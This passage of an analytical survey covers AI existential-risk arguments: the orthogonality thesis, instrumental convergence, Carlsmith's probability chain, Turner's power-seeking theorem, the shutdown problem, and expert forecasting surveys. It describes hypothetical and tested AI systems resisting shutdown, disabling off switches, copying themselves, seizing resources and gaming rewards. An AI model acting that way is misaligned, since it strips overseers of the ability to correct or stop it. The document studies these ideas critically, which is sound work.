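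Häggström's reply shows less about real machines, because he assumes a machine with a single final goal that settles every comparison. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. That is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about whether the machines people build will have a single final goal. Most people don't seem to have one, which Häggström attributes to confusion about what we want.

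The two premises also allow that a superintelligence could have any goal but be very unlikely to have a harmful one. Häggström counts any probability above zero as a risk, which makes the conclusion easy to reach. He adds that he does not mean a tiny probability, and puts existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at somewhere near 10%. That estimate comes from a book-length argument, not from these premises.

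### Moral facts and motives

Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning fails if moral facts can motivate any mind that learns them. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and that a mind that can work out mathematical facts should also be able to work out moral ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the same comparison with mathematics and adds that a machine with genuine moral agency would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

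Knowing what is right may not be enough, since people often know it and do something else. The argument therefore also depends on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Häggström uses the term "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that moral facts exist, that intelligent minds can discover them, and that discovering them is motivating.

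The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality. About 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

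Dung argues that internalism would not make a superintelligence safe even if it were true. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice but feel no motivation to act on either. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is only using moral words, without making genuine moral judgments. In the same way, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the killing would still have happened.

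Bostrom had already allowed for an answer like this. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but observed that the man could still be superb at planning. A machine could likewise plan superbly and lack whatever faculty makes moral facts motivating.

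Dung's answer works if internalism is, as he reads it, a theory about what counts as a moral judgment. A Kantian could make the stronger claim that rational insight itself produces the motive, but that is a claim about how minds work, and someone would have to show that it holds for machines.

Dung thinks even moral knowledge usually would not lead a machine to reform itself, because changing a goal is usually bad when judged by that goal. Häggström's paperclip maximizer keeps its goal for the same reason.

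*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals in this way. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This is a reasonable objection to a claim about all rational agents. It applies less to a machine designed to choose whichever act leads to the most paperclips, because that machine would judge dropping the goal by the same standard as any other act, while it still has the goal.

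People do revise their goals, so Dung needs a relevant difference between people and machines. He first suggests that a person's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is unconvincing, because people also revise their loyalties and causes, and these aren't obviously means to food and oxygen. He also suggests that training fixes a machine's goals by a process independent of its intelligence, which may not be true of people.

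Even a machine that obeyed moral facts might wipe out humanity. If pleasure is the only good, the machine would have moral reasons to remake the universe much as the Golem Genie does, and people would not survive. Häggström recalls that Bostrom's 2014 book suggested a compromise, in which almost all of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and people would keep the Milky Way.

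### From possible minds to likely ones

Evidence for the strong reading has to come from how people build machines. Dung points to reinforcement learning, where designers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they specify, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. In such systems, goals and skill are separate. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks from just any reward. If only certain rewards can produce such broad ability, the goals of a system that has it would be somewhat limited.

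Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suspicion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. This reply is enough to defend the weak reading of the thesis but not the strong one, because responding to moral considerations involves more than reasoning about them. If that responsiveness normally develops along with intelligence, amoral superintelligences could be possible but rare.

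The truth may also lie between the two extremes. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could picture a machine's goal as moving around while the machine reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. If there are a moderate number of places where it could settle, designers would have to find out which are good and start the machine close enough to one of those.

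In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen drew on biology to reject any sharp split between intelligence and values. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste serves at once as a prediction that the berry is poisonous and a judgment that poison is bad. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they reject a bad choice before natural selection can eliminate the animal for making it. He thinks animals' knowledge and values evolved together in this way.

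He then argues that a machine needs something similar. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No machine could list all the options and score each one against its goal, so it must ignore almost all of them from the start, and Heylighen thinks values determine which ones it considers. Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and they learn human values along with it. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production would have zero probability of proposing human flesh as a raw material.

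The arithmetic shows that any workable intelligence needs a filter, but not that the filter has to be moral. Go has far more possible games than chess, and AlphaGo narrows the options with a filter that contains no ethics: it learns which moves tend to lead to a win. A machine could in principle learn in the same way what is relevant to making paperclips.

Heylighen's argument is stronger when he limits it to language models, which do learn from people, but he is still too confident in his figure of zero. The psychologists Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, note that a highly capable model does not show the same moral alignment if it has had no safety training or if someone has removed the effects of that training. Heylighen also warns that AI agents able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours and, for instance, compete with people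 for electricity. He therefore accepts that an intelligent machine could have bad values, and his argument is best understood as a case against the strong reading.

### What ordinary people expect

Myers and Everett tested whether people without philosophical training expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 people, mostly British.

In one study, 695 people read that experts had rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI as very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants who read about high intelligence also expected higher morality. In another study, 739 people read that Tom or OmegaAI was low in one of the traits until a breakthrough (a pill for Tom, an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI) raised it dramatically. When the breakthrough raised intelligence, expected morality also rose, by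 about 0.2 points for Tom and 1.1 for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale.

These participants might only have meant that a more intelligent machine would understand moral rules better, which is plausible. Three further studies therefore measured *moral competence* and *moral motivation* separately. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting whether actions would turn out well or badly, and explaining why they were right or wrong. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Myers and Everett also told participants to take intelligence in roughly Bostrom's sense, as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards.

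In one of these studies, 192 people read about Tom and 170 read about OmegaAI. The table shows how the ratings changed after the breakthrough.

| Rating (seven-point scale) | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (could be chance) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 (weak evidence) |

Participants had learned only that OmegaAI was now much better at getting what it wanted, yet they expected it to care more about others. The last study asked 365 people how much the breakthrough would change each trait. They expected competence and motivation to rise in both Tom and OmegaAI, and they expected both to become more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence sometimes made AI seem more dangerous, sometimes less, and sometimes made no difference. Myers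 and Everett suggest that two effects compete, since a more capable machine can do more harm but people also assume that it has better motives.

As Myers and Everett say, these opinions can't show whether the orthogonality thesis is true. They don't even show that participants reject its weak reading. Someone who knows only that a machine is intelligent can guess that its morals are good while accepting that they might not be. The participants also read short descriptions of imaginary agents, and people may behave differently with a real machine.

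The guess that greater intelligence brings better morals also has some support today, because more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgments. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety work. People who attribute it to intelligence instead may see less need for that work. They would also have no reason to trust new models less if developers cut back on it.

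## Whether advanced AI would seek power: the argument since 2008

In a lecture in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine whose only goal is to play chess could be dangerous. He said that unless its designers were very careful, a powerful chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", fighting any attempt to turn it off, breaking into other computers to copy itself, and stealing resources.

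If the robot plans ahead and its goal is to win, it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to seek more computing power, which would help it play better, and to keep its present goal, like Häggström's paperclip maximizer. Omohundro expected it to get around any lock on its own code, much as the Golem Genie could get around rules added from outside. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the lecture, calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

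Omohundro expected almost every kind of AI design to end up behaving as if it were maximizing expected utility, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for trips and never be better off. He expected a machine that could rewrite itself to remove such flaws. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if somebody clever offers it the right series of bets. An agent that avoids betting can stay a little inconsistent and save itself the effort of checking its beliefs.

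### Five means to almost any end

In 2012 Bostrom gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the thesis that some means improve the chances of so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology, and having more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests that the agent feels an urge, and the argument requires only that the agent can work out a reason to pursue these means.

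He also described when each of these reasons stops applying. Software that can copy itself has little reason to care about any one copy. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has attached itself to a rock for life and no longer needs to swim. An agent surrounded by equally powerful competitors may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources.

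Most of these limits matter much less for a superintelligence with no rivals. Bostrom considers one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but a machine that maximizes expected utility and has no better use for the resources never has a reason to stop. The example shows that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, but it assumes that nothing counts against further checking. A designer could prevent the endless checking by making the machine assign negative value to the disturbance it causes.

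*AI prediction case study 5* splits Omohundro's thesis into a weaker claim, that an ordinary AI design could end up with such drives, and a stronger one, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim. A forecast requires the stronger claim, as well as assumptions about what people will build and whether they could correct their mistakes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

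In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, set out all these assumptions separately and gave each a probability. The report concerns "APS systems", which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans using a model of the world; and that model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people.

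Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true. A system is "misaligned" here if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build APS systems at a price worth paying | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
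| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

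The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any possible circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humans losing control. People might respond to disasters on that scale with recalls, laws or bans, as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power.

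He didn't trust the numbers much. Using low and high values for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He invited readers to substitute their own figures. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so many readers would raise the probabilities of the first two premises. Setting both to 100% brings the total to about 10%, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about how such agents would behave and whether people could stop them.

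### What the multiplication hides

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true, and people find this hard to do. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Someone who considers the premises one at a time will give each 50% and multiply to get 12.5%. This is less than half the correct answer, which is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26%. The estimate is too low because learning that premise 3 is true is evidence that alignment is hard, and so should raise the probability of premise 4 from 50% to 68%.

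Carlsmith warned about this. He also warned that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the earlier answer and made the two consistent. He also noted that catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound if the individual figures are right.

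In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned. He accepted its conclusion but thought its estimate of the risk was too low. He put the probability that the systems would be possible by 2070 at 85%, a premise like the third at 95%, and catastrophe after that at 95%, which comes to about 77% overall. Soares thought survival required many things to go right, so the long chain of premises should describe the path to survival rather than to catastrophe. Carlsmith and Soares agree on the logic, and the gap between 5% and 77% comes almost entirely from how hard they think it will be to align these systems and to recover from failure.

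### A theorem about keeping options open

In the same year, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize part of the argument mathematically in a paper called "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". In a simple example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. It then stays in that end state forever. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn at random from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so continuing is the best choice three times in four.

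The result doesn't depend on any particular distribution. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, to the four end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining eighteen. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simplified account of how the theorem extends this to more complicated environments. If two acts lead to separate regions, and the possibilities in the first region include a relabelled copy of all the possibilities in the second, then at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the first act as favour the second.

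Turner and colleagues also defined the power an agent has in a state *s*:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of ½, the average of a single draw, and the position with three options has a power of ¾, the average of the best of three draws.

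"Power" here means only the ability to get what one wants, and the definition doesn't mention people. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

The theorem also doesn't predict which reward functions training will produce. It only counts them, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling. The theorem would still be true if training made shutdown the best state for 99 systems out of 100. A developer who rewarded finished tasks and never thought about shutdown could just as easily make continuing best nearly every time. The three-in-four figure describes only the shuffles, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how often machines will resist shutdown.

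Even the count depends on how one describes the situation. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland offers nine end states and continuing offers three, the same reasoning favours Dreamland nine times in twelve. If that reasoning were sound, designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible agent would surely see little difference between counting one flock of sheep and counting another, so the number of end states is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

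Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár added training to the model in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would lead it to perform perfectly in training. Training then places no limits on the rewards of states the agent never visited, so the shuffling argument applies to those states. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that real systems learn general features of situations. If the assumption held, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would still be as likely as not to steal an albino snake. I agree that the assumption is implausible, but a system that generalizes well about theft can still generalize badly about its own shutdown.

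### Weaker forms of convergence

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow starts from a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown and asks what its rationality alone would lead it to do. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but a much less alarming one. Disempowering humanity might close options by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep an option doesn't necessarily want to make it as secure as possible by removing every threat. Gallow shows that a few constraints on what agents might desire leave only a small number of convergent goals. He concludes that predicting harmful power-seeking requires more definite assumptions about the agent.

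Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim has limited predictive value, because it is often impossible to say which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a fortune or a large group of laboratories gives an agent more power depends on whether it wants to win elections or cure diseases. This is less of a problem when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since control over everything includes both. The claim is therefore most useful for predicting what agents would do in the extreme cases that worried Bostrom.

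### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument run together three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the first claim. Money would help him with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the second claim doesn't follow from the first. The third claim is much stronger still. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, few people would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people find the prospect of ruling it unappealing, and aren't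 just pessimistic about their chances.

Defenders usually support the third claim by saying that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow a government to make them drink more. To be dangerous in the relevant way, a system must either care far too little about people losing control or care enough about something else to outweigh that loss.

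The second possibility is easier to overlook. Suppose a system counts human disempowerment as a loss of a million points and each paperclip as a gain of one. It would leave people alone if taking over brought it only a thousand extra paperclips, but not if it brought ten million. Such a system could behave well for years, and its concern for people would be real, but no fixed amount of concern is enough if its other goal has no upper limit and the potential gain from taking over keeps growing.

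Thorstad accepts that training produces wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then kept collecting keys in settings where it should have been opening chests. But he considers these systems too simple to show much about advanced ones. Stuart Russell imagines a machine that gives everyone tumours so that it can find a cure for cancer faster. In response, Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

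This reply works against the Golem Genie, which takes every instruction literally, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because a model gives up nothing by refusing in conversation. Thorstad himself observes that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

Thorstad also denies that Turner's theorem can fill the gap. The theorem may help explain why a machine already trying to take over would resist being turned off, but that is a different question from why it would try to take over. An agent that wants to save whales will also try to put itself in a good position to save them. Thorstad gives little weight to the fact that shuffling an agent's values would usually make them worse. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't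 follow that he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random. The analogy can't settle whether AI training is as dependable as a decent upbringing, which is the point in dispute.

### The shutdown problem

In an example from Scientific American, a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A machine that did nothing would meet the first two conditions, so the hard part is meeting all three.

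Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed. For example, suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it stays on and none if it is shut down. If leaving the button alone means a 50% chance of shutdown and interfering cuts this to 10%, the agent expects 5 units from leaving it alone and 9 from interfering.

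*Revisiting the shutdown problem* asks whether results like this show that people couldn't stop an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad compares the problem to walking his dog, which would rather eat something it has found but drops it when he tells it to. He likens Thornley's agents to a dog that nobody has given a command. In Thorstad's version, people can first ask the agent to shut down, and the request changes two things.

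An urgent request to shut down changes what the agent believes, because it is a sign that something may be about to go badly wrong. If the agent in the example now sees a 20% chance that carrying on will lead to a disaster worth −100, carrying on is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and it would rather shut down. The request can also change what the agent prefers directly. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the outcome. But an agent that respects people's wishes may well care about tampering after they have asked it to stop.

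Russell's off-switch game relies on much the same reasoning, and both work only for an agent that cares about the disaster. A paperclip maximizer that hears people pleading for their lives learns mainly that they are about to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume this sort of indifference, but says they would have to argue for it. He adds that an agent which always does what people want is a much higher standard than people need, and gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years, and dogs, unlike a superintelligence, are not cleverer than their owners.

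Some language models have already resisted shutdown in tests. But Thorstad points out that the most detailed study involved no serious harm, and that clearer instructions removed the resistance in a follow-up on three leading models.

Thorstad also worries about the drawbacks of the solutions. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Such an agent picks at random from the available run lengths, then does as well as it can in that time. In a game where an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or nine if it first presses a button that delays shutdown, an ordinary agent learns to collect nine, while a neutral agent averages five. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score because the researchers' measure compares it only with the best play for each length. They acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by useful.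 Whether the loss in performance is worth accepting depends on how likely catastrophic resistance to shutdown is. Thorstad gives reasons to doubt the existing arguments for such resistance but doesn't estimate its probability.

### What each side still has to show

Carlsmith had answered some of these objections in advance. To the objection that humans don't usually seek power, he replied that it depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the odds are bad, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People are also restrained by living among equals, by laws, and by their scruples. An AI system that could gain power easily would lack the first of these restraints and perhaps the second. Thorstad's bank example also removes the restraints of equals and laws, since he stipulates that he would get away with the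 robbery, and he still wouldn't rob the bank. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on AI systems having something that functions like a conscience.

Another objection is that evolution made people hungry for power and that AI systems have a different history. Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on evolution, but he agrees that developers could train systems not to seek power, whereas evolution involved no such effort. They might even produce a system that has a bad goal but never considers plans that involve gaining power. He thinks this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would understand how power would serve its goal and would have to ignore this every time.

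Carlsmith's premises also require less than Thorstad's third claim, which is about a wide range of intelligent agents. They require only *some* of the systems in use to seek power, and the damage can be the combined effect of many systems. If companies ran a thousand independently trained systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having catastrophic goals, the chance that at least one had them would be 63%. This makes the fourth premise easier to defend but the fifth harder, because one bad system among 999 good ones might be easy to contain. Real systems are far from independent, however, because companies run huge numbers of copies of a few models. If one copy has bad goals, the others probably do too.

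The two sides also have different aims. Thorstad asks whether the arguments establish that AI would seek catastrophic power, and he thinks they need to be that strong because of the attention governments now give to the risk. Carlsmith gave his third premise a probability of only 40%, so he never claimed to have established it. A reader could accept everything in Thorstad's two papers and still put the probability of such a catastrophe at several percent.

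Thorstad notes that some defenders of convergence, including Leonard Dung, and Adam Bales and colleagues, define it only as the claim that certain means are useful for many goals. That version is hard to deny, but the rest of the argument then depends on misalignment. Bales has also distinguished three senses of "disempowerment" and argued that much of what the word covers could fall well short of an existential catastrophe, which gives some reason to think Carlsmith's 95% for the last premise is too high.

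Defenders therefore still have to show that the training methods developers actually use are likely to leave some powerful systems with goals that outweigh their concern for people, and that nobody would catch those systems in time. Carlsmith named the step from planning to power-seeking as one of the places where his own abstractions were most likely to mislead. Sceptics don't need to show that AI will be perfectly aligned, but they do need evidence that whatever restrains a system in ordinary use will still restrain it when power is easy to gain and people can no longer take it back, or that people could contain the exceptions.

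## What expert surveys found between 2012 and 2023

Carlsmith first put the risk from power-seeking AI at 5% and Soares put it at about 77%, but neither figure shows what most people in the field think. Researchers had been polling AI specialists on such questions for decades, though at first only in small groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes two early polls. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the future of machine intelligence. When asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said this would take more than fifty years.

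### Four groups of experts, 2012 to 2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because it might put some people off. Müller and Bostrom posted the paper on a preprint server in August 2025, so its figures can look newer than they are.

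| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
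| The 100 most cited living AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

Each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The 31% in the bottom right corner is the average probability they gave to the worst two, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. Respondents also thought a very fast intelligence explosion unlikely, with a median estimate of a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years.

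The overall results depend heavily on who replied. People who attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median of 2040 was also the overall median. The most cited researchers gave a median ten years later and were much less confident that superintelligence would follow. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups were drawn, which probably helps explain why so many people in those groups replied.

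The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, though three answers are too few to show much.

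### Medians and means

Across all 170 replies, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few extreme answers can move it a long way. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 3000. The median is 2040, but the mean is 2233, a date that nobody in the group expects or comes close to expecting. Nobody could answer with a year before 2012, but the form went up to the year 5000, so extreme answers could only pull the mean later. (Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% chance, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of both figures.)

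For dates, the median is usually a better summary than the mean. The choice is harder for probabilities of disaster. If nine people put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. The median describes the typical opinion, but someone who has to decide what to do, and thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right, should use the mean.

### The AI Impacts surveys

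In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the last two surveys. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for addresses for everyone who had published at six leading venues the year before, wrote to about 20,000 people, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses.

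The 2016 survey used Müller and Bostrom's term "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it much more strictly, requiring that unaided machines be able to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. That difference alone could explain why its forecast date was about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
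| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The dates in the first two rows are the years in which respondents' average probability reached 50%, not medians or means of individual dates. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Someone who thinks the event will never happen therefore contributes a probability near zero. In 2023 the team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so one such answer would have added about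 58,000 years to a plain average of 1,714 dates.

The expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but respondents from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. For the 18 individual tasks in the 2016 survey, however, respondents later moved 15 of the expected dates further into the future and only 3 closer.

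Some of the experts' expectations already look wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel roughly 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that over a couple of months in 2026, AI agents found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions.

The median respondent in 2023 gave about even odds that a version of Good's feedback argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In this version, technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty.

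### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The 2023 dates for tasks and jobs are 69 years apart. The gap was wider in the earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Yet the two questions seem to be about almost the same thing. A job such as a surgeon's consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what job could be left.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Different people answered the two questions, but the survey software assigned the questions at random, so it is very unlikely that one group happened to be more optimistic. The questions differed in two other ways.

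The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about jobs did not. This difference could explain some of the 69-year gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought war or some other disaster was very likely to hold science back for decades.

The question about jobs also came at the end of a series. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. This seems the more likely explanation, and researchers could test it by asking about full automation first.

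A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. The survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given chance, such as 50%, of machines beating people at every task. It asked the other half how likely this was within a given number of years, such as 20. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines the two, so it is an imprecise measure of what AI researchers believed, and many of them probably had no settled belief.

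### The answers on extinction

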